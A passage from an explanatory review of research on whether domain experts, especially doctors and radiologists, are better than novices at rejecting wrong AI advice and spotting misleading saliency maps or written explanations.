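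Everyone reviewed the same 40 photographs, each with a saliency map and a name for the animal, which was right for 19 photographs and wrong for 21. Some participants saw all the right names first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. After every five photographs, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The task did not include the correct names, so participants had to judge for themselves whether each name was right, which only someone who recognised the animals could do reliably.

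Novices' trust stayed high in both orders, and they overestimated the system's accuracy. Experienced people who saw the right names first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. At the end, 21 of these 28 people described that change in their own words.

Knowing insects helped people see the mistakes, but the experienced people who saw the errors first did not adjust their trust nearly as well when the system improved. Their trust started low and stayed fairly low, even though the last 19 names were all correct. Only 8 of these 27 people said their trust had risen, and 5 said it had fallen. One participant noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous".

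The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to insects. Most of the novices were studying computing, so they may have had different attitudes to AI from the start. Participants also rated whether each saliency map suited the accompanying answer. Those ratings might have shown whether the experienced group was better at judging explanations, as opposed to insect names, but the published results concern trust and estimated accuracy instead.

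### Knowing which features matter

Experts can also judge whether the AI is using sensible evidence. An experienced lender who sees an AI favour a loan because of one feature of the application may know that the feature is a poor predictor of repayment.

Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The Effects of Domain Knowledge on Trust in Explainable AI*, tested whether giving non-experts this knowledge would change how they used an AI. Participants invested in a simulated peer-to-peer lending market, where individuals lend to other individuals, with help from an AI assistant that sometimes gave wrong advice. Some participants also received information that expert decision-makers had identified as relevant. According to Ford and Keane, this information explained why a given factor influences the decision.

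People who had the information relied less on the AI when it was wrong. Comparing existing experts with novices would be weaker evidence that knowledge causes this change, because experts may also be older, more confident or more interested in the task, and any of these could affect how they treat advice. When researchers decide who receives the knowledge, the groups should otherwise be similar, so a difference in behaviour is more likely to come from the knowledge.

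But the participants may simply have become more reluctant to follow the AI, since they also trusted it less and their overall investing performance did not change. Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports a more favourable result from a lending experiment with 60 people. Participants saw domain knowledge on a separate display, received it through the AI assistant, or received none. Those given domain knowledge relied less on wrong advice and performed better.

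Reading a few facts on a screen also doesn't make someone an expert. An entomologist learns to recognise insects through years of practice, and people can't gain that ability from captions in a short session. The lending experiments therefore support the idea that knowing which features matter helps people resist wrong advice, but they don't show how much of an expert's advantage comes from that knowledge.

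In an online experiment with an AI decision aid, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) found that people with more domain expertise trusted the aid less. Their paper, *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, concludes that explanations are vital for these users but may be overrated for people who know little. Ford and Keane report that, in the same study, explanations increased experts' trust but not non-experts', and suggest that experts combine the explanation with what they already know. If so, experts get more out of a good explanation, but their increased trust doesn't show that they would reject a bad one.

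### When an explanation exposes its own fault

Non-experts can sometimes catch errors too, if the explanation is bad enough. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 online workers whether sentences from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. The researchers collected the data in 2019, and the AI was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. Its explanations listed the words that most influenced the prediction, such as "normal" and "clear" for a healthy ear.

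At least three people judged each sentence in each condition, and Genc and colleagues used the majority answer. The table covers the sentences that the majority got wrong without AI.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76.4% right | 88.9% right |
| AI wrong | 25% right | 50% right |

Explanations made people more likely to accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, so people seem to have learned something about the quality of the predictions. When most people were already right without AI, explanations made no significant difference.

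Genc and colleagues point to explanations that had no apparent connection with the diagnosis. For some wrong predictions, the AI gave words such as "left", "canal" or "cochlear nerve" as signs of an abnormality. A reader without medical training can see that "left" is not a symptom.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The published averages imply only about 50 majority votes in the row where the AI was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so people would score 50% by guessing. The explanations may have persuaded readers to ignore the AI without helping them understand the sentence. Different people worked in each condition, so the experiment did not record anyone changing their mind.

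Still, a non-expert can notice several kinds of fault without knowing the right answer. The reasons may be irrelevant, as "left" was. They may contradict each other, for instance if an explanation describes the lungs as clear in one sentence and full of fluid in the next. They may also conflict with something else on the screen, which is probably how novices in the bird experiment were able to respond to mismatched pictures.

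People often fail to use such clues. In the job application experiment, half the participants saw bar charts showing how features such as grades and English skills affected each score. When a score was wrong, its chart was wrong in the same direction. For example, one chart counted an applicant's above-average final grade and fluent English against them. Anyone could have checked this in the CV, and Hunsicker and colleagues designed the charts to help people realise that the score was wrong. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw no explanation.

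One reason may be that people don't always read explanations carefully. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that many participants in its online study spent little time on them. The radiology classifier's crude reasons may also have made its error easier for lay readers to spot. A fluent medical argument for the same wrong prediction would give them much less to notice.

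### Experts have to spend time using their knowledge

The mechanisms above all require some work from experts, who may be tempted to skip it when they use AI systems. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a technology company, who had 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company.

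As the instructions explained, the dataset did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. When Ma and colleagues gave the whole task to the agent in a single prompt, the agent built this measure from the same variables it then used to make predictions, an error called label leakage. The resulting model appeared to be over 90% accurate, but it had only learned to reproduce the agent's definition of leaving.

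Ma and colleagues classified eight participants as experts, based on the participants' own ratings of their data science skills and experience. The experts averaged 51% on understanding of their own work, compared with 22% for the other twelve. Their analyses were also somewhat more valid (59% against 50%), but their notebooks, which held the code and results, were about 15 percentage points less complete. Experts more often explored the data, divided the task into steps and questioned the agent's output, which left them less time to finish.

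Being an expert was not enough to catch the leakage. It appeared in 11 of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, and none of the people who wrote those notebooks noticed it, including four experts. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of those three handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. The two people who noticed or deliberately avoided leakage were both data scientists.

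Participants also reviewed a prepared notebook without AI help. It reported correlations very close to zero, such as −0.005, but its text explained what a negative correlation would mean. None of the 20 participants pointed out that there was effectively no relationship to explain, but 70% noticed that the analysis left out people who had not adopted the tool under study. Participants found it easier to spot problems in the text itself, and most of the planted errors they missed required checking a statement against the evidence.

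Because the study had so few participants, all from one company, Ma and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses for further research. The differences in validity are small, and the study can't establish that expertise caused them. But it suggests why experts who could form an independent answer may not do so. Forming one takes time, and a finished notebook gives them little sign that they need to.

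### What subject knowledge cannot check

The insect experiment clearly shows why subject knowledge can't establish that an explanation is faithful. The experiment used no classifier. Instead, an entomologist on the research team wrote the names and drew the saliency maps, marking the parts of each animal she would use to identify it.

Experienced participants could judge whether the marked parts were useful for identification, and they could often recognise a wrong name. But they could not have worked out from their knowledge of insects that the maps did not come from a working model. If developers trained a real system to give the reasons that entomologists find most convincing, entomologists would tend to approve of its explanations regardless of how it had reached its answers.

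## Are specialist and senior doctors harder to mislead with wrong AI advice?

Subject knowledge should help a doctor recognise a wrong diagnosis, even though it can't show her how an AI reached it. Several research teams have tested this by giving doctors wrong advice. Some compared specialists with doctors from other fields, and some compared senior specialists with junior ones. They mostly varied whether the advice was right, not how good the explanation was, so their results are more about whether doctors catch wrong answers than whether they notice misleading explanations.

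### Radiologists and other doctors on the same X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight cases each. Every case included a chest X-ray, a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Doctors in internal and emergency medicine often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists.

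Radiologists were 40.1 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors were 37.5 points more accurate. Gaube and colleagues also published the shares of doctors who got both or neither of their wrong-advice cases right. Together, these figures are enough to calculate how many diagnoses each group got right.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
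| Radiologists | 749 of 828 (90.5%) | 139 of 276 (50.4%) |
| Other doctors | 574 of 762 (75.3%) | 96 of 254 (37.8%) |

Radiologists led by 15 points when the advice was right and by 13 when it was wrong. This suggests that they are better at reading chest X-rays in general. If specialist training gave them extra protection against bad advice, their lead should have grown when the advice was wrong.

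Participants saw the advice from the start, so we don't know what they would have answered alone. The other doctors would probably have missed more of these cases anyway. If so, the advice misled them less often than the table suggests.

Gaube and colleagues call doctors susceptible if they got both cases with wrong advice wrong, which was true of 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors. Another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others got both right. Each doctor saw only two such cases, so some would get both wrong or both right by luck. If every radiologist had the same 50.4% chance of getting each case right, about 25% would get both wrong and about 25% would get both right. The actual figures are only slightly higher, so they give little reason to think that some radiologists are consistently easy to mislead.

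The radiologists do seem to have been better at noticing that something was wrong. Participants also rated the quality of the advice, and these ratings come closer to measuring detection than the diagnoses do. Wrong advice lowered the ratings by about 1.0 point among radiologists but only 0.4 among the other doctors. But noticing a problem didn't always lead to the right diagnosis. Doctors in both groups were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, and some apparently accepted advice they doubted.

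Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as AI. But the label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, so a specialist who rates AI advice lower may still follow it as often as a colleague's.

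Correct and incorrect advice led to especially different results in two of the cases. To diagnose them, a doctor had to know that X-ray readers often miss abnormalities behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. General medical knowledge doesn't help much with knowing where readers tend to make mistakes.

### Junior and senior readers of mammograms

Among radiologists, seniority may matter too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The supposed AI suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms, then the wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40. It could also display a heatmap over the image.

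The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

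In the X-ray experiment, the specialists were more accurate whether the advice was right or wrong. Here, the three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right and differed only when it was wrong. This is better evidence that experience helps people resist bad advice, rather than just making them more accurate in general.

Most of the benefit appeared in the most senior group, whose members averaged more than 15 years of experience. The moderately experienced readers did only five percentage points better than the inexperienced ones. Even the very experienced readers assessed only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That figure is based on at most 60 readings, because there were only five of these readers and each saw 12 wrong suggestions.

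Dratsch and colleagues also measured how strongly the suggestions biased people's ratings. When the supposed AI chose too high a category, the average bias was 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 among the moderately experienced and 1.2 among the very experienced. The inexperienced group differed significantly from each of the others. Bias improved more steadily with experience than accuracy did.

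Nobody read the mammograms without AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also noted in its report on the study. The groups' similar scores when the AI was right could therefore mean that they were equally skilled, or that juniors matched seniors by copying the AI. Seeing ten correct suggestions in a row also gave everyone good reason to trust the system, which may have made them easier to mislead.

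Wrong advice can also change where a radiologist looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of mammograms that contained cancer. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A specialist who would recognise a tumour on close examination can still miss it if the AI's advice leads her to look less closely.

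Similarly, Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, found that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level of experience, including experts, although the least experienced gained the most from good AI support.

### Gaining from right advice is a different matter

Less expert doctors may also have the most to gain from explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians a series of chest X-rays with advice that was always right. In some cases, an annotation on the image showed where the suggested condition was visible.

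Annotations raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among doctors in internal and emergency medicine (p = .042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = .120). With annotations, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists.

That only one of these gains was statistically significant is weak evidence that annotations helped one group more than the other. The gains differ by just over two points, and a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance could easily produce a difference this large (p ≈ .5). The main statistical model didn't include a test for this difference. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and on the hardest case the annotation seemed to help them considerably too.

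The advice was never wrong, so the experiment can't show who would catch a mistake. An annotation that helps an emergency doctor notice a real broken rib might just as easily convince her that a harmless shadow is a tumour. A doctor who relies more on annotations can benefit more from correct ones but may also be more easily misled by wrong ones.

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) included wrong advice in a similar experiment with 220 physicians. They compared local explanations, which mark features of the X-ray under review, with global ones, which show a typical example of the suggested condition. Doctors who saw local explanations made more accurate diagnoses when the advice was right. The researchers also measured "simple trust" by how quickly people sided with or against the advice. But both radiologists and other physicians showed more simple trust in local explanations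 whether the advice was right or wrong.

### When the AI argues its case in words

Language models can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Duhaime and colleagues tested how 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians used an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and offered different types of explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

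According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from lead author Orson Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% with a language model's explanation when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. These were the largest changes from any type of explanation. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students were noticeably more likely than experienced doctors to defer to wrong advice.

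Xu interprets the results to mean that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. The results fit this interpretation, but the physicians' accuracy would also have stayed steady if they had paid little attention to the AI.

The timing of the advice may be part of the reason primary care physicians resisted wrong advice about skin conditions while many radiologists accepted wrong advice about X-rays. Xu and colleagues found that both physicians and lay people deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgment. In the X-ray experiment, doctors saw the advice from the start. The results may therefore apply reasonably well to hospitals where the AI's answer is already on the screen when the doctor opens the case, but poorly to settings where doctors commit to a diagnosis first.

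Doctors who answer before seeing AI advice can still give up correct diagnoses. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians who worked in dermatology, 43 of whom had finished specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answer to each, along with the textbook or clinical guideline passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answer.

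With this help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Their RAIR was 0.64 (110 of 171 cases) and their RSR was 0.65 (31 of 48). These rates give a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of almost exactly 0, which means the physicians could tell right advice from wrong to some extent and didn't lean towards accepting or rejecting it. Their d′ is higher than the roughly 0.4 in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, but the tasks differ too much for us to attribute the difference to the dermatologists' expertise.

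Whether physicians kept their own right answer depended heavily on whether they thought the cited passages supported the AI's wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages did, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control how convincing the passages were. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already leaning towards it may have been more inclined to see support for it. Still, the results suggest that specialists can be good at rejecting wrong advice when they find the evidence weak, and fairly bad at it when the evidence looks relevant.

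### Rare blood diseases

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, compared four groups of seven doctors at one Chinese hospital: doctors who had recently finished residency, attending physicians from fields other than haematology (the study of blood diseases), attending haematologists, and consultant haematologists. Each doctor diagnosed five cases three times: first alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

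Both groups of non-haematologists improved significantly, but the haematologists did not, partly because they had started with high scores. By the second attempt, the four groups no longer differed significantly. The reasoning did not significantly improve scores beyond what doctors had gained from the list, although it was the part that should have helped them judge whether the suggestions made sense.

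Yu and colleagues report that doctors' answers were far more likely to stay the same or get worse when the model left the correct diagnosis off its list, which they call a biased output. The odds ratio was 46, but the estimate is extremely uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 5,868. The "unchanged or declined" category included doctors who abandoned a right answer, but also doctors who started with a wrong one and had little chance of improving with a list that lacked the right one. The odds ratio therefore doesn't measure how often the AI misled doctors. It also covers all 28 doctors together, so it can't show whether haematologists resisted bad lists better than the others.

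The doctors rated biased outputs as much less useful, but they gave these ratings after the researchers had revealed the true diagnosis, when it was clear that the list had not helped. The low ratings therefore don't show that the doctors had noticed the problem before then.

### Does training in AI protect doctors?

Knowledge of AI might make doctors more careful with its advice, whatever their specialty. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

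Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some faulty ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the group given some faulty recommendations. Only half of that group's recommendations contained errors, so if the other half did no harm, first-choice accuracy on cases with faulty recommendations must have been about 29 points lower than in the error-free group. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger.

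The trial shows that wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. The published summary also doesn't compare senior physicians with junior ones.

### A task where specialists had no head start

Specialists followed wrong AI advice more often than non-specialists in one study. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues asked ten lung cancer specialists and ten non-specialists (residents and general oncologists) to predict how patients with advanced lung cancer would respond to immunotherapy. Each doctor assessed ten patients, first without AI and then with a model's predictions and charts showing how factors such as blood test results had contributed to each prediction.

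When the model was wrong about whether treatment would control a patient's disease, the specialists followed it 72.2% of the time and the non-specialists 63.6%. Each group made only 100 assessments, and the model was wrong in just some of them, so the nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. Doctors as a whole adopted the model's right suggestions 74.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the specialists adopted its wrong ones.

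The specialists may have failed to resist wrong advice because they weren't very good at this prediction themselves. Without AI, the doctors were right about disease control 57% of the time, with no significant difference between the two groups. Treatment controlled the disease in 65 of the 100 patients, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 65%, the same as the doctors scored with the model's help. A lung cancer specialist knows far more than a resident about treating the disease, but nobody can reliably predict from a patient's records whether treatment will control it. A specialist whose own prediction is little better than a guess has no strong reason to prefer it to the model's.

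In a bird or X-ray study, someone with enough skill can usually see the right answer. But when the task is to predict an outcome, even the most qualified person available may not be able to tell when the prediction is wrong.

The two groups also agreed more about disease control once everyone had seen the model's predictions. Their agreement rose from 0.11 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. This matters for organisations that ask a senior colleague to check a junior's AI-assisted work, as some users of wildlife identification software do. If the senior sees the same AI output, the two may agree because both followed it, which would make the second opinion a weaker check than it appears.

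### How much difference does expertise make?

When specialists or senior doctors are more skilled at the task, they usually give fewer wrong answers after wrong advice. The advantage was about 13 percentage points for radiologists over other doctors in the X-ray experiment, and about 26 points for the most senior mammogram readers over the least experienced. Neither figure is a good general estimate, because the first probably reflects radiologists' greater overall accuracy, the second depends on five people, and the lung cancer study had the opposite result.

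The wider evidence that AI can mislead doctors has similar weaknesses. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) judges that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large the harm is. The review includes the mammography experiment and a trial of doctors with AI training. The difference between experts and non-experts must be even more uncertain than the average effect of wrong advice, because researchers have to estimate it from smaller groups.

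Part of the inconsistency comes from treating specialty and years of practice as the same thing. All 27 mammogram readers were radiologists, so they would have counted as experts in the X-ray study. Yet the inexperienced ones were right only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, so being a radiologist was not enough to protect them. The non-specialists in the lung cancer study included residents, who have less experience, and general oncologists, who may have plenty of experience in a broader field.

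The four groups in the blood disease study partly separate specialty from seniority. On the first attempt, without AI, attending physicians from other fields did significantly worse than attending haematologists, and did not differ significantly from doctors just out of residency. Consultant haematologists did not differ significantly from attending haematologists either. Skill at diagnosing these diseases therefore seems to have depended more on specialty than on seniority, though with only seven doctors per group, the study could have missed real differences.

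Experience probably helps most when it comes from doing the same task. In the X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses (p = .003), while experience made no significant difference among the other doctors. An emergency physician can work for 20 years and still read far fewer X-rays than a radiologist does in five. Even among radiologists, years of experience did not significantly predict who would misdiagnose both cases that came with wrong advice, but with only two such cases per person, the experiment was poorly suited to finding such a link.

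## Do doctors notice when the explanation itself is wrong?

A saliency map, which marks the areas of an image that an AI used, can show that the AI is relying on irrelevant evidence, and doctors may still follow its advice. In a 2023 trial, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model, and three with a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw the models' saliency maps.

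One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article about the trial, shows one of the model's maps. The colour falls on the bones, outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

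Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it moved from there, in percentage points.

| | Advice only | Advice and saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy that clinicians lost because of the biased model, a gain that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have had no effect, or they may have restored almost two thirds of the lost accuracy.

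These maps showed the model's fault. Any doctor knows that bone density is no evidence of pneumonia, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the result. But readers also had to understand that the coloured areas marked what the model had based its advice on, and that colour on the collarbone meant it had used something irrelevant. Someone who took the colour for a technical glitch would have missed the fault. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

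The trial measured clinicians' diagnoses, not whether they noticed the odd colouring, so some may have noticed it without knowing what to do about it. Still, anyone who responded by ignoring the AI should have been right about 73% of the time, assuming the cases were equally hard. The group that saw the maps scored nine percentage points lower, so the biased advice must have influenced many of them.

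The US Food and Drug Administration asks developers of medical AI software to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The trial gives little reason to think that general hospital staff can do this from a saliency map, and it can't show whether radiologists would do better.

### Doctors react to bad pictures more than to bad text

The clinicians in that trial saw only maps, so we don't know whether written explanations would have helped them more. Kayser and colleagues compared the two with 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 chest X-rays, 20 with the AI's advice alone and 20 each with the advice plus a saliency map, a written explanation, or both. Participants believed that each set of advice came from a different AI, but it all came from the same classifier.

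If doctors judge the reasons they read, good explanations should make them more willing to accept advice, and poor ones less willing. This should improve accuracy in the "convincing" (right advice, good explanation) and "revealing" (wrong advice, poor explanation) cases, and reduce it in the "misleading" (wrong advice, good explanation) and "confusing" (right advice, poor explanation) cases. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with advice alone.

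| | Convincing and revealing | Misleading and confusing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | about −1 | no clear effect |
| Saliency map | about +2 | −4.9 |
| Text and map | +6.3 | −3.9 |

The rounded figures come from the published gaps between formats. In another passage, Kayser and colleagues give the gain from text and map together as 4.3 points. The loss of 3.9 points is not quite statistically significant (p = .06).

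With maps, especially when combined with text, accuracy rose when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice and fell when it didn't. Doctors must therefore have taken in some of the difference between good and bad explanations. The losses in the right-hand column partly reflect this attention, because a doctor who ignored the explanations would not have lost accuracy.

Text alone produced almost no such pattern. Instead, it made people more likely to accept the AI's finding, which they did 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other formats. When the advice was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. In the misleading cases, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI when they had text than when they had no explanation.

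In the confusing cases, where the advice was right but the explanation was poor, people who read text were 6.6 points more accurate than people who saw maps, because they again followed the advice more often. Measured by accuracy alone, this would count as a success for written explanations, but the most likely reason is that readers overlooked or ignored false statements.

The time people took also suggests that they didn't notice the errors. They spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 42.8 seconds on one with a text explanation, so they probably read the text. But they took no longer when the explanation was wrong, and someone who noticed a false statement about the lungs might be expected to stop and look again.

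A misplaced patch of colour may simply be easier to spot than a false sentence. A doctor can see at a glance that a map marks the wrong part of the lung, but to check a sentence about shading at the base of the left lung, she has to find the place and decide whether the shading is there.

The doctors nevertheless ranked text first on average and saliency maps last, and thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a survey of 33 physicians. They gave the highest ratings to a written report combined with a box drawn on the image, but half of them trusted false diagnoses across all types of explanation tested.

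Explanations meant to make an AI safer can cause new errors, as in the misleading cases. *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022), a study of 44 cardiology residents and specialists reading heart tracings, calls this the white-box paradox.

All of these differences warrant some caution. Good and poor explanations came with different X-rays. The statistical model allows for some X-rays being harder than others, but there were only 80 of them. Several results are significant only at the 5% level, and there were many comparisons. "Good" and "poor" are also relative, so an explanation in the better-rated half could still contain a false statement.

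### Does step-by-step reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

A language model can give far more detail than the short sentences in that experiment, which might give a specialist more to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images.

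One group of radiologists worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis.

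Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. But their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 don't support this. When GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, the table counts only the first one.

| | Brief advice | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
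| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The radiologists do not seem to have read the step-by-step reasoning critically, since errors in it did not make them more doubtful. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they gave it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was wrong and 90.8% if the reasoning was right. When the diagnosis was wrong, they gave it 30.4% of the time, about as often as radiologists who saw hardly any explanation. Both the step-by-step format and the brief advice protected people from wrong diagnoses much better than the list did.

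With brief advice, the figure dropped from 90.1% to 81.2% when the explanation was wrong. The percentages fit whole numbers of answers only if the lower figure comes from two cases (39 of 48 answers). The drop could therefore mean that doctors read the explanations carefully, or that those two cases were hard to diagnose.

#### Where the extra accuracy came from

The same conversion into whole numbers shows why radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning than with brief advice. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases, and the radiologists gave its correct diagnosis in 340 of their 460 answers (73.9%). With brief advice, GPT-4 was right on 15 cases, and the radiologists gave its correct diagnosis in 320 of their 480 answers (66.7%). This 7.2-point gap accounts for the whole published advantage, so the cases where GPT-4 was wrong must have added about the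 same amount to both groups' scores.

About 4.4 points of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point lead came from the one extra case that GPT-4 got right. The other 2.8 came from radiologists accepting right diagnoses more often. Spitzer and colleagues still found the step-by-step group ahead after adjusting for the correctness of the advice and explanations, as we would expect if the reasoning made right answers more persuasive. But when they looked only at cases where the correctness of the advice and explanation was the same in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

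Radiologists also often rejected a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one. The step-by-step group rejected GPT-4's wrong diagnosis in 64 of 92 answers. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so this group must have scored below GPT-4's 80% overall. Fewer than 28 of its 92 answers can therefore have been right.

#### Did they miss the wrong reasoning?

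The figures are consistent with GPT-4 giving right reasoning for eight of its 16 right diagnoses and wrong reasoning for the other eight. Radiologists who could recognise the disease in the scan had good grounds for giving the right diagnosis whether GPT-4's reasoning was right or wrong. When it was wrong, they may have noticed and sensibly kept their own answer. Because nobody recorded a first answer without AI, we can't tell these radiologists apart from those who believed the faulty reasoning.

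The 94.0% and 90.8% may also be the wrong way round. In the check limited to cases with the same correctness in every format, the step-by-step group's accuracy was 94.02%, which is exactly 173 of 184 answers across eight cases. If these were the eight cases with right reasoning, then 94.0% is the figure for right reasoning and 90.8% is the figure for wrong reasoning. Wrong reasoning would then have made radiologists slightly less willing to accept a right diagnosis. This hardly changes the conclusion, because the difference is only six answers out of 184 either way.

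Experience and specialty made little difference to which format worked best. The step-by-step group tended to be more accurate than the no-AI and list groups, both among radiologists with less than 12 years in the field and among those with more. Among general radiologists, the step-by-step group was more accurate than the list group (p = .011), and its advantage over the brief-advice group narrowly missed significance (p = .0504). On cases that matched their own specialty, specialists were 13.0 points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than without AI. These comparisons cover only accuracy, and Spitzer and colleagues don't report whether senior radiologists or specialists were less likely to follow wrong advice or more likely to react to wrong reasoning.

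Explanations can also affect how confident doctors feel without changing what they decide. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives further results from the skin-diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues. A language model's explanations improved primary care physicians' accuracy by 17.7%, compared with 25.8% for the AI's prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. With the explanations, the physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right, while lay people often became more confident even when the AI was wrong. The physicians may have been judging the explanations to some extent, though this did not clearly improve their diagnoses.

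### Changing only the explanation

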